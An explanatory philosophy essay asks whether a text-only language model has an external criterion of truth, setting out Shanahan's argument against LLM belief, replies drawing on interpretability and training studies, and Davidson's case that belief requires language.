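# Whether the external world, other speakers or agreement with them can ground a language model's assessment of truth

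## What a text-only language model is and what it means to assess truth

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, that computes which piece of text is likely to come next in a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built around such a network. Much of what they produce is true, but this leaves open whether they also judge it to be true, and how they could find out that something they produced was false.

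A person who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda can check by driving to the border, opening an atlas, asking a Rwandan, or arguing with a friend who disagrees. Murray Shanahan argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a model trained only on text can do none of this and so does not hold beliefs in the full sense. The philosopher Donald Davidson had used a similar argument in 1982 to question whether belief is possible without language.

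### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, including punctuation. "Burundi is south of Rwanda" might be five tokens or eight, depending on how a given model splits the names. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) defines the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

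Training adjusts the parameters so that texts people actually wrote come out as probable as possible. At each position in a very large corpus, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token the author really used. The quantity it tries to make small is the loss:

loss = − Σ log P(next token | preceding tokens)

The sum runs over every position in every training text. Suppose "Rwanda" is a single token. If the model gives it a probability of 0.9 after "Burundi is south of", that position adds about 0.1 to the loss (using natural logarithms), whereas a probability of 0.01 would add about 4.6.

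The formula contains only the tokens that people wrote and the probabilities that the model gave them, so no term in it refers to truth. Suppose the words "The country south of Rwanda is" occur four times in a small corpus, followed three times by "Burundi" and once, mistakenly, by "Uganda", which lies to the north. If nothing earlier in the texts distinguishes the mistaken case, the loss is lowest when the model gives "Burundi" a probability of 0.75 and "Uganda" 0.25, at an average of 0.56 per occurrence. A model that gave "Burundi" 0.99 and "Uganda" 0.01 would be more accurate, but its loss would be about 1.16, roughly twice as high, so training would push it to give "Uganda" a higher probability.

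Truth does matter indirectly. Most people who write about the borders of Rwanda get them right, so a network that predicts their sentences well will mostly produce true ones. *PretrainRL* (2026) says that the objective forces a model to absorb a great deal of factual knowledge, but that the uneven frequency of facts in the data is a primary source of false output, because the model fits those frequencies.

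Cleaner data would reduce a model's errors only so far. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analysed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from its corpus, on the assumption that the corpus contains no errors. They divided plausible strings into valid ones and errors, and turned the model into a classifier by counting a string as valid whenever the model gave it more than a certain probability. They tested this classifier on an even mixture of valid strings and random errors. They proved that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which the classifier misclassifies strings, less some correction terms that are usually small. The error rate can be high for facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of birthday facts occur exactly once in the data, one should expect a freshly pretrained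 model to give false answers on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. A model that always answered "I don't know" would escape the bound, but it would model text very badly. The set-up matters as much as the theorem here, because the researchers supplied the division into valid strings and errors, and the model is not given that division in pretraining.

### The network and what engineers build around it

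People use "language model" for both the network and the product they chat with, which causes a good deal of confusion. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, a clarification of his earlier paper, defines the network strictly, as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution over the next one. He calls this the "bare-bones" model, shortened here to "bare model". By itself, it can't hold a conversation or even write a sentence. To produce text, something must repeatedly draw a token from the distribution, add it to the text and run the function again.

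A conversational agent embeds the bare model in two loops. The inner loop draws tokens one after another until a reply is complete, and the outer loop alternates these replies with the user's messages. The bare model also needs help to answer questions, because a question followed directly by its answer is not very common in human text. Shanahan pointed out in 2022 that a play script, with speakers' names in front of their lines, is much more common. Developers therefore put a hidden preface before the user's question to introduce a knowledgeable AI agent and give a few sample exchanges in script form. The model then continued the script. Developers now also do much of this through fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further so that it is better at answering questions.

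Engineers can add more to a bare language model. Shanahan arranges the resulting systems in a hierarchy, from simple conversational agents, through systems that take images and systems that fetch web pages or run Python code, to systems that control a robot and receive input from its camera. The "whole system" is the bare model together with whatever surrounds it. Its boundary is only partly a matter of choice. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) counts a source of information as part of the system only if it can affect the output in question. Without some such limit, one could credit every chatbot with the resources of human science because a scientist somewhere might check its output.

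A text-only model is one whose training data and inputs consist of text alone. This is different from being a bare model. A simple conversational agent can be text-only although it is more than a bare model, and a bare model whose training included photographs is not text-only. Few of the leading chatbots of 2026 are text-only, since they commonly accept images, search the web and run code. Reynolds therefore treats the text-only model as a limiting case, a baseline for measuring what each addition changes. Shanahan's original argument is also clearest about this case.

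### Belief and its standard of correctness

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than people do in everyday speech. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) describes it as the attitude people have when they regard something as true, with examples ranging from the existence of God to Jakarta being bigger than some other city. A belief need not involve doubt or deep reflection, so people's belief that they have heads counts too.

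Belief is a propositional attitude, a mental state that takes some stance towards a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "Burundi is south of Rwanda" and its French translation express the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the usual form for reporting a propositional attitude as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A is the attitude and P is the proposition. For example, Alice believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda, Bob doubts that it is, and a third person hopes that it is.

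These attitudes differ in how they can go wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* contrasts belief, which is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, with desire, which is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) compares believing that one is head chef at a French restaurant with imagining it. If the person is not head chef, the belief is defective for that reason alone, even if it makes them more confident in the kitchen, but nothing is wrong with the imagining. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a state without that standard is not a belief, even if it represents the world in detail.

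Hofweber and colleagues base an argument about language models on this. They grant for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world. In a model that has only been pretrained, those states are supposed to help assign the right probabilities to tokens. A state that represented the world falsely but improved the predictions would be functioning correctly, like the 0.25 for "Uganda" in the invented corpus. The standard of correctness for these states is therefore fit to the data, and they are not beliefs. The argument applies even if the network contains an elaborate internal model of the world, because the function of that model is also to improve prediction.

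They do not extend this conclusion to every language model. Fine-tuning often uses human ratings of a model's answers, and if the raters reward truthfulness, tracking truth can become part of the function of the model's internal states. They therefore think a fine-tuned model can have beliefs even though the pretrained model it came from had none. Shanahan gives fine-tuning much less weight and describes the result as still a model of the distribution of tokens in human language, slightly skewed towards what raters approve of. Whether fine-tuning gives the internal states this function depends largely on whether the raters reward what is true or what looks true to them.

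The argument assumes that the training objective settles what an internal state is supposed to do, which is open to doubt. Natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction, but few people would infer that a human belief is correct whenever it helps its owner to have children. If natural selection can leave humans with states that are correct only if they are true, the loss function alone does not show that a pretrained model has no such states. This objection does not affect the claim that anything with beliefs must have some states for which being false counts as a failure.

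That requirement explains why producing true sentences is not enough. Hofweber and colleagues remark that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow does not know which animals have passed. Assessing the truth of a statement means judging it true or false in a way that could be corrected, which requires something that could reveal an error.

### Three questions about one sentence

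The question "What is the basis of truth?" can mean at least three different things, and people arguing about language models often switch between them. When the question is asked about the sentence "Burundi is south of Rwanda", each meaning has a different answer.

The natural answer to what makes the sentence true is that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. Correspondence theorists generalise this answer and hold that a belief is true if it corresponds to a fact, which here consists of two countries and a relation between them. Coherence theorists hold instead that a belief is true if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. Both theories concern the nature of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) presents the coherence theory as an analysis of that nature and "not simply a test or criterion for truth".

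One can also ask what gives the sentence its content. The word "Burundi" stands for a particular country, and if it had instead been the name of the country north of Rwanda, the same five words would be false. Something must explain why the name refers to the country it does. Candidates include the name's causal history, the habits of the people who use it and the speaker's intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) distinguishes a theory that assigns contents to expressions from a "foundational" theory, which states the facts that give expressions those contents. The question about content calls for a foundational theory.

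Finally, a criterion of truth is something a subject could use to tell whether the sentence is true. For Alice, it might be a compass bearing, an atlas or her Rwandan colleague. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*, a person could identify a criterion without any theory of what truth is, and could have a well-developed theory of truth but no idea how to tell which propositions are true.

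Shanahan's argument is about the criterion of truth. He doesn't address the nature of truth, and he takes no particular stand on meaning. Some authors, though, think the question about content must be settled first, because a string of marks that is about nothing is neither true nor false, so there is nothing in it to check. Even the correspondence theory rests on relations between words and things, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth*, it stands or falls with the general theory of how words refer. Davidson tied truth and content even closer together, since he held that interaction with other speakers and a shared world gives thoughts their content.

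Reynolds distinguishes having content from being able to detect a new error, and argues that the first does not guarantee the second. His example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory may produce it with a calibrated instrument whose logs and standards would expose an error. A text-only system may produce it because such figures are common in laboratory reports. The sentence has the same truth conditions in both cases, but only the laboratory has a way to detect a mistake. Reynolds's distinction seems right. It is harder to make sense of a system that can detect errors but whose words have no content, since a check has to be a check of something. A successful argument that a model's words have no content would therefore also settle whether the model has a criterion of truth.

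### The world, other speakers and agreement

A criterion of truth is external if it does not depend on the subject's own say-so. A criterion that depended only on that would be of little use, because whatever seemed right to the subject would count as right. Shanahan says that a bare model lacks both access to an external reality against which its words might be measured and the means to apply any other external criterion, such as "agreement with other language-users". Other speakers and agreement with them are worth treating separately, so with the external world there are three candidates for what could ground an assessment of truth.

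The world grounds a subject's assessment of a statement when what the statement describes can itself affect whether the subject keeps or drops it. For example, Alice believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and she drives south out of Rwanda and arrives in Burundi. If she had arrived in Uganda instead, she would have had to change her mind. Observation, measurement and experiment all work this way.

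Other speakers are a ground when someone with their own access to the matter can contradict the subject. Alice's Rwandan colleague, for example, can tell her that she is wrong and give a reason. Atlases and encyclopedias also count, since they record what other people found out, although they cannot answer an objection.

Agreement is a ground when a match between several people's judgements counts as the sign of truth, whatever access any of them has to the matter. In Shanahan's story, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda. She does not quite trust him, so she asks a chatbot too, and both correctly answer "Burundi". If both had answered "Uganda", they would still have agreed, and Alice would have needed a compass, an atlas or a better-informed friend to discover the mistake.

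## The argument that a text-only model has no external criterion of truth

BOT, the chatbot in this story, is a bare model with a hidden preface and a dialogue loop. It has no search engine, camera or body. After Bob and BOT both answer "Burundi", Alice might reasonably say that they both knew which country was south of Rwanda. Shanahan thinks "knew" has a different sense in each case.

### What Bob can do and BOT cannot

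Bob understands that the question comes from Alice, that she will hear his answer and that it will affect what she believes. After many years together, he also has a fair idea of what she already knows and what she thinks of him. He therefore replies with the communicative intent of telling her a particular fact. On Shanahan's account, BOT has no such intent, because it doesn't know that a person asked the question or will read the reply.

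Bob can also check his answer by looking for himself, consulting Wikipedia or a book, asking someone who knows the subject, thinking the matter through, or arguing it out with his peers. People rarely do any of this before telling a friend where Burundi is, but it matters to Shanahan that Bob could, and that he and Alice broadly agree on what would show him to be wrong. Shanahan doesn't go through the list for BOT, but BOT's design largely determines which of these checks it can make.

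| Way of checking | Bob | BOT |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | Drives south out of Rwanda | Has no sensors and cannot move |
| Consulting a source | Opens an atlas | Has no search engine and cannot reopen the texts that shaped its parameters |
| Asking someone who knows | Phones a Rwandan | Can reply only to whoever writes to it |
| Thinking it through | Remembers that the road from Kigali to Bujumbura runs south | Can produce the steps of the same argument |
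| Arguing with peers | Defends his answer when Alice doubts it | Can exchange messages with Alice, but has nothing further to consult |

Reasoning is the least clear case. Shanahan finds it harder to settle whether systems like BOT reason than whether they have beliefs, because logic is neutral about content. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever the words mean. So a system's lack of access to the world doesn't count against its logic. But neither Bob nor BOT could establish by logic alone whether the road to Bujumbura runs south.

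### The argument in steps

The argument runs through four sections of the 2022 paper and never appears there as a list. It can be set out as six premises and a conclusion:

1. A bare model does nothing except model which words are likely to follow which others.
2. Knowing that a word is likely to follow certain others is different from knowing what the completed sentence states.
3. Nothing has beliefs about the shared world, in the full sense, unless it can distinguish truth from falsehood. An essential part of that capacity is the ability to update beliefs on evidence from that world.
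4. Distinguishing truth from falsehood requires access to a reality against which one's words can be measured, or else some other external criterion, such as agreement with other language users.
5. A bare model has no such access and no such criterion.
6. A dialogue system as simple as BOT does not supply them.

Therefore neither the bare model nor BOT has beliefs in the full sense.

The conclusion follows from premises 3 to 6 alone. Premises 1 and 2 are meant to counter the idea that anything that reliably produces "Burundi" must already know some geography.

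Shanahan allows that a model "knows" which words typically follow which, but he thinks that treating this as knowledge of geography is a category mistake, a confusion of two different kinds of thing. A model knows in the same sense that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but there is no such thing as knowing *that twinkle twinkle little*. He also compares three prompts that a model completes by the same operation, although a human reader sees a different relation to truth in each. "Neil Armstrong" is the right answer to a question about the real Moon, "the Shire" completes a sentence about Frodo Baggins that is true only in Tolkien's fiction, and "little star" completes a rhyme in which the only fact at issue is the wording.

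The nursery rhyme shows that someone can know how a string of words continues without knowing any fact it states. Alice can complete the rhyme this way, but she completes the sentence about Rwanda because she knows some geography. Premise 2 is therefore true, but it leaves open how a model arrives at "Burundi".

The presence of information doesn't settle the matter either. Shanahan accepts that a model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge, including everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia captures, but an encyclopedia contains knowledge too. If Alice said that Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda, she would be using a figure of speech. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine a more general form of this comparison, which they call "bibliotechnism". This is the view that language models, like libraries, are tools for passing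 on information. On this view a model's words, even in entirely novel passages, have meaning only in the derivative way that a photocopy does. So a defender of the encyclopedia comparison can accept that BOT composes sentences nobody has written before. The comparison is a weaker guide to what happens inside BOT. Unlike an encyclopedia, BOT computes its next sentence, so we can ask whether it does so by keeping track of what is true.

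Premise 3 is plausible if it means that a system needs a general ability to update in order to have any beliefs at all. It concerns this requirement, not the strength of BOT's evidence about Burundi. If Bob kept saying "Burundi" after maps, journeys and several Rwandans had all contradicted him, and he was like this about everything, Alice would eventually stop treating his sentences as views about the world. A stubborn person who can't be argued out of believing the Earth is flat is not a counterexample, because they will still change their mind about whether it is raining.

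The remaining steps depend on what counts as access and what counts as a criterion. Shanahan argues that crediting the bare model with beliefs is the wrong kind of claim altogether. He thinks it makes sense to ask whether a whole system such as BOT has beliefs, but that BOT falls short of having them because it cannot use the words "true" and "false" in all the ways that people do.

In a footnote, Shanahan separates his question from Davidson's, which was whether belief is possible without language. Shanahan asks what else must be true of a system that produces fluent sentences before one of those sentences expresses a belief or another propositional attitude. Davidson holds that belief requires language, while Shanahan holds that producing language is not enough for belief, and one can accept either claim without the other. A dog that seems to believe its owner is at the door is a problem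 for Davidson's claim but not for Shanahan's, and BOT could lack beliefs even if dogs have them.

### What follows from the training objective

In the 2022 paper, Shanahan considers the possibility that a large enough network, in learning to predict text, has developed mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge or belief. His reply goes further than the argument needs. He says that no mechanism inside the bare model can by itself respond to whether the words it predicts are true, because the model just models which words are likely to follow which.

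Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a model trained only to predict text could still have beliefs about what is true. An investor may care only about profit and still have beliefs about companies, because accurate beliefs are how she makes that profit. Similarly, keeping track of what is true might be a good way to predict text. In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe the mistake as inferring how a system achieves its goal from what the goal is. They conclude only that belief in language models is a live hypothesis. Because accurate beliefs bring little advantage in some situations, one has to look inside the models to find out whether they have them.

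Other arguments that start from a low-level description have the same gap, which Millière and Buckner (2024) call the "Redescription Fallacy" in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. A piano can be described as a collection of hammers striking strings, but it would be silly to conclude from this that it cannot produce harmony. The inference needs evidence that a system of hammers and strings, or of next-token predictions, lacks the capacity in question. Shanahan gives no such evidence for his sentence about internal mechanisms.

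There is now a worked example of how prediction can reward sensitivity to truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained very small language models on artificial texts, each of which makes two statements. One text might give the capital of France and then Churchill's nationality. In a proportion ρ of the texts both statements are correct, and in the rest the answers are random. Suppose a model has memorised the correct answers. If it reads that the capital of France is Paris, it can confidently predict "British" for Churchill. If it reads that the capital is Rome, the text is unreliable and almost any nationality might follow. When there are very many possible answers, a model that keeps track of this reduces its average loss on the second answer by

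H(ρ) = − ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

If 80 per cent of the texts are reliable, the saving is about 0.50, using natural logarithms as before. The saving is largest, at about 0.69, when half are reliable. The small models first memorised the facts and then, more slowly, came to separate true contexts from false ones in their internal activations.

The set-up assumes that falsehoods cluster, and to some extent they do in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues looked at news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2 per cent of the marked events were false, and two events from the same article were both false roughly twice as often as chance would predict. Full-sized models also seem to track truth internally, since *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) finds that large ones are strongly sensitive to it.

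So Shanahan's sentence is too strong if it means that nothing inside a bare model can vary with the truth of what it reads. But the example also gives his wider argument some support. In these artificial texts, the "true" answer is the one that occurs most often with its subject. If most texts had placed Uganda south of Rwanda, the same mechanism would have marked "Burundi" as the error. Detecting a falsehood also doesn't lead the model to avoid falsehoods. When it reads that the moon landing was a hoax, it can lower its loss by raising the probability that the text will later call the Earth flat. Such a model is sensitive to something that usually coincides with truth, and it uses this to predict both true and false sentences.

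### "Just" a next-token predictor

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, object to Shanahan on other grounds. They agree that language models predict tokens, but ask why the description should stop there. If one insists on what is "really" going on, a model only crunches numbers and isn't even a next-token predictor. People call it a next-token predictor because developers adjusted its numbers to predict tokens, and that history gave the system its function.

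But functions can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when children started playing with it and the manufacturer redesigned it for them, with colours and moulds. Chemists developed WD-40 to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but that has not become its function, because the manufacturer seems never to have reformulated the basic product for that purpose. Grzankowski and colleagues think chatbots resemble Play-Doh, because developers train them further to answer questions, give advice and tell jokes.

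This reply covers less than its title suggests. By the WD-40 standard, a model that has only been pretrained is still just a next-token predictor, even if people use it to answer questions, and premise 1 describes such a model. The argument is better for fine-tuned models, though answering questions to a user's satisfaction is a different function from giving true answers. Shanahan thinks fine-tuning changes little.

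Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that token prediction cannot explain why models differ in what they do well. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why the first is good at answering questions about pitchers and bad at answering questions about whisking eggs. They compare the view that models "just" predict tokens with the gene's-eye view in biology, which treats genes as the only units on which natural selection acts. Organisms copy genes, but selection also depends on how whole organisms fare in the world, which a biologist who looks only at genes will miss. Similarly, a model builds sentences token by token, but it does so with a learned network of associations that reflects the structure of whole sentences and paragraphs.

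More recent work supports the idea that higher-level descriptions are useful. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found that a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, predicts a capable model's answers across 16 differently worded prompts. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists "just next-token predictors" as a misconception, though it accepts the phrase as an accurate description of the mechanism.

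None of this supplies the missing criterion of truth or challenges premises 3 to 6. Grzankowski and colleagues explicitly set aside whether models are sensitive to meaning, and they don't discuss how a model could find out that it was wrong. BOT's associations, or even its degrees of belief, could explain its answers very well even if BOT had no way to check any of them.

### The word "belief" and the pot of water

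In a November 2024 note that cites this criticism, Shanahan says he never meant to defend the "just" view and wishes he had written some sentences more carefully. For example, he had said that many tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, where "cast as" would have been better. The first paper had already allowed that a system based on a language model could, in principle, deserve to be described in terms of belief.

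He explains that he is concerned with how people use words, in the spirit of Wittgenstein's later philosophy. When he writes that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for what a model says, even where it would be appropriate if a human said the same thing.

Shanahan gives the example of someone asking whether a nearby pot is full of water. A person can walk over and look, but a simple conversational agent can't. He regards the original use of the word "belief" as belonging to situations like this, in which people engage with the world, find something out and adjust what they say and do. A bare model is furthest from such situations because it is completely passive, and belief is closely connected to behaviour. A conversational agent at least does something, and each further capability, such as accepting images as input or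 controlling a robot, reduces the need for caveats when saying that it has beliefs.

This makes the conclusion a matter of degree and changes the status of premise 3. In the first paper, the ability to update on evidence from the world looks like a condition that a system either meets or fails. In the note, it is closer to a feature of the central cases that other cases share to varying degrees. This position is easier to defend but less decisive. Saying that BOT believes Burundi is south of Rwanda stretches the word "believes", much as people stretched "memory" to cover computers and now use it without a caveat. The stretch is risky because people who hear the word "belief" will expect BOT to be able to do what Bob can do, including going to see whether the claim is true.

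### A scholar who cannot leave the library

Premise 5 still needs a test, because people also learn most of what they know about distant countries from text. Suppose a scholar who grew up among other people now lives in a library with no windows, telephone or visitors, and wants to know which country is south of Rwanda. Three gazetteers give Burundi and one gives Uganda. She cannot travel there or ask a Rwandan, so she can only check books against other books. She finds that the author who gave Uganda is careless elsewhere, and settles on Burundi.

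It would be very odd to deny that she believes this. Premises 1 and 2 don't count against her, since she does more than predict how the sentence ends. But premise 5 seems to count against her as much as against the model, because she has no access to Burundi or Rwanda and no speaker to agree with. One could reply that books are a form of access, because people who had been to these places wrote some of them. Shanahan should accept this, since he counts consulting a book as one of Bob's ways of checking. But the same sort of people wrote the texts that trained the model. If text can give the scholar evidence about the world, the fact that a model receives only text cannot show that it has no access to the world.

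She also shares one of the model's weaknesses. If every book in the library gave Uganda, and all the maps and travellers' accounts agreed, she could not discover the mistake. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested something similar on small models. Each mathematical problem appeared in the training text once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely reproduced these frequencies would give correct solutions 50 per cent of the total probability it assigned to correct and wrong solutions in the test. When the errors were random, models with 86 million parameters gave correct solutions 59 per cent, while smaller models did not exceed 50 per cent. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, models of every size gave correct solutions less than half, between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent, and most of the shortfall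 arose because the false solutions were shorter.

Training generally filtered out scattered errors better than systematic ones, as comparing books would. One exception was a consistent rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for it. The scholar can check mathematics by doing the sum herself, but she has no equivalent check for geography.

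She nevertheless passes the test in premise 3, which requires a general ability to update on evidence from the shared world. The library is part of that world, so if she thinks the atlas is on the third shelf, she can go and look, as one can with the pot, and may find that she was wrong. She holds her beliefs about Burundi as someone who has been corrected by things and people all her life, a background that neither a bare model nor BOT has.

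In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) imagines a "pure thinker/talker", a being that receives and produces language but has no other senses. He argues that such a being is possible and that it could learn mathematics, scientific laws and much history from what others told it. It would have only a partial grasp of sensory concepts such as red, and arguably of spatial ones, so it might understand "south" less fully than the scholar does. Chalmers doesn't claim that language models are beings of this kind. If such beings are possible, a subject doesn't need to look for itself, provided it can understand what others tell it and revise its theories accordingly. Premise 4 already allows for this, because it accepts other external criteria in place of direct access to reality.

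The scholar therefore differs from a bare model chiefly in how she responds when texts disagree. She infers that at least one author is wrong, chooses another book to help settle the question, and gives up the answer that fares worse. The model is trained to reproduce the disagreement in its predictions. If it can recognise the careless author's style, its best prediction is "Uganda" whenever he is writing. It doesn't choose its next text to settle a doubt, and its parameters stay fixed after training.

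This is a better reason to accept premise 5 than the fact that the model has only text, but it makes premise 6 less secure. Alice's messages to BOT are also text. If she writes that she has just driven south out of Rwanda and arrived in Burundi, she gives BOT evidence from the world, much as a traveller's book gives evidence to the scholar. BOT may well change a wrong answer as a result, although its parameters stay the same and the change may not last beyond the conversation. Whether BOT has applied a criterion of truth depends on whether it would also have accepted an equally confident message saying that her drive south had taken her to Uganda, which is north of Rwanda.

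## Davidson's argument that belief requires language

Davidson's argument is about creatures in general, including dogs, snails and week-old babies. He gave the first version in *Thought and Talk* (1975), where he claimed that a creature cannot have thoughts unless it can interpret someone else's speech. That version failed to persuade many readers, as he later acknowledged, so he tried a different approach in *Rational Animals* (1982), which he reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001).

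In the later essay, Davidson calls an animal rational if it has propositional attitudes, which he also calls thoughts. These thoughts may be confused, contradictory or badly supported, so a person with an absurd belief is still rational in this sense, while a snail is not. Zoologists can't settle which animals are rational just by watching them, because someone first has to say what would count as evidence.

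### The dog and the oak tree

The philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story to show that dogs think. A dog is chasing the neighbour's cat, which runs toward an oak but turns at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog misses the turn, rears up against the oak and barks into the branches. Someone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up that oak tree, and Malcolm thought they would almost surely be right.

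Davidson asks what exactly the dog is supposed to think. Suppose the oak is the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog then believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? For a person, that belief is different from the belief that the cat went up the oak. Alice could believe that the cat went up the oak but think the maple is older, and we could find this out by asking her. Davidson finds it hard even to make sense of the question when it is about the dog.

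The example applies a standard test. If "The cat went up that oak tree" is true, it stays true when "the oldest tree in sight" replaces "that oak tree", because both phrases refer to the same tree. After the words "Alice believes that", the same replacement can turn a true sentence into a false one. Philosophers call this semantic opacity, and Davidson treats it as a mark of talk about propositional attitudes. If the replacement makes no difference in a sentence about what the dog thinks, it is doubtful whether "thinks" attributes a propositional attitude to the dog.

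He had used a similar example in 1975, asking whether a dog that knows its master is home also knows that the president of the bank is home, if that is who its master is. Davidson also pointed out that a choice reveals little by itself. A man who takes an apple and leaves a pear may prefer apples, or he may prefer red things or whatever is on his left. Further trials make some explanations more likely than others, but the usual ways of testing them rely on words at some point. It is harder still to see how a creature without speech could show that it hopes everyone is loved by someone.

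One reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* attributes to David Armstrong, is that the observer at the window isn't describing how the dog thinks of the tree. She only means that there is a particular tree, and the dog thinks the cat went up it. Armstrong thought that people ordinarily talk about animals' beliefs in this way. Davidson considers this reply and answers that the dog must still have some way of picking the tree out. If it thinks of the thing as a tree, it needs many other beliefs, for example that trees grow, need soil and water, or burn. No particular one of these is required, but if the dog had no such beliefs, there would be no reason to say that its belief was about a tree. It also needs beliefs about cats, and it needs them just as much if it only hopes or fears that the cat went up the tree.

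Perhaps the dog picks out the oak by its look and smell, using a concept that doesn't match any English word. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers think that researchers could work out what such a concept covers by studying which things an animal tells apart, and could then define terms to fit it. This seems a good answer to the worry about substitution, because it suggests that the dog can have a belief even if observers don't yet know how to describe it.

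How many background beliefs a creature needs is less clear. Davidson applied the requirement even to people. He doubted whether the ancients who supposedly thought the earth was flat had beliefs about the earth, because they didn't know that it was one of several large, cool, solid bodies circling a hot star. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that no two people share nearly all their background beliefs, so on this view no two people could have beliefs about the same thing. Davidson can reply that there is no fixed list, and that two people may both know enough about trees without knowing the same things. But he also says that a thought cannot change its place in the network of other thoughts without becoming a different thought, and the objection seems to work against that claim. The weaker claim, that a believer needs some related beliefs but no fixed list of them, is easier to accept.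 But a dog might meet that requirement with a few beliefs, such as that trees stay where they are, that cats climb them and that dogs can't.

Davidson does not rest his case on these considerations, which he says suggest only that "there probably can't be much thought without language". That is about as much as they support. The substitution test shows that observers lack the evidence for fine distinctions, but the dog's thoughts may be coarser than Alice's. The need for many beliefs shows that a thinking creature must behave in complicated ways, but not that some of this behaviour must be speech. Glock (2000), in *Animals, Thoughts and Concepts*, similarly thinks that animals can have simple thoughts, although describing them is awkward because human words for belief have connections that go beyond anything animals do.

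### What the thesis allows

Davidson's thesis is that a creature with no language has no thoughts. He does not claim that every thought needs a sentence to express it. People often can't find words for an idea, or feel that the author of an editorial has put the matter better than they could. He also denies that thinking is just silent speech. But a thinking creature must be able to express many thoughts and, above all, interpret the speech and thoughts of others. It need not share a language with them in the ordinary sense, since two people can understand each other while speaking differently.

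In 1975 Davidson rejected an easier argument for the same conclusion. Suppose "Jones believes that snow is white" means that Jones, if he were speaking honestly, would utter a sentence that translates "Snow is white". A belief would then be a disposition to utter certain sentences, and only creatures with language could have one. Davidson saw no good reason to accept this. He thought the sentence about Jones describes a state of mind, and that nothing in the analysis of the sentence prevents a creature without language from being in the same state.

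He also accepts that people can explain and sometimes predict what animals do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. This works for dogs and frogs much as it does for humans, and nobody has a practical alternative. But someone can be justified in giving such an explanation and still be wrong. Davidson imagines a person who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and can explain the movements of one only by supposing that it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes it can do so by moving as it does. Davidson's better explanation is that people with that desire and those beliefs designed and built the missile. This explains its movements without attributing to it the potential for the rich range of behaviour that a thinking creature must have.

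The missile example shows little about the dog, because the ignorant observer goes wrong only in that a better explanation is available, and Davidson admits that for animals there often isn't one. Many animals also resemble humans far more than missiles do in the range of their behaviour. Davidson therefore needs to identify something that thought requires and only language can supply. If he can, people may go on explaining the dog's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it while accepting that it has none.

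### The coin in the pocket

The main argument has two steps:

1. A creature cannot have a belief unless it has the concept of belief, which is the grasp that a belief is a state that may be true or false.
2. A creature cannot have the concept of belief unless it has language.

Davidson thinks that every other propositional attitude depends on beliefs, so on his view a creature without language cannot hope, fear or intend anything either.

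Davidson approaches the concept of belief through surprise. Donald Weiss had argued, against Malcolm, that a creature without language could reflect on its own beliefs. Weiss imagined Arthur, a kind of superdog from another planet, who hatches on Earth and grows up alone while people watch him through one-way mirrors. Arthur heats a piece of shiny metal and tries to hammer it out, but the heat hasn't softened it. He tries again more methodically and fails again. He paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson complains that some of Weiss's wording assumes Arthur has thoughts, but he agrees that if Arthur really is surprised that the metal won't bend, he has thoughts about his beliefs.

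In Davidson's own, simpler example, a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. Davidson says that to be surprised, the man must be aware of a contrast between what he believed and what he now believes. It isn't enough for him to stop believing there is a coin, or to be startled, which requires no prior beliefs, as when a bang startles a baby. He must realise that his earlier belief was false. This is a belief about a belief, so he needs the concept of belief to have it.

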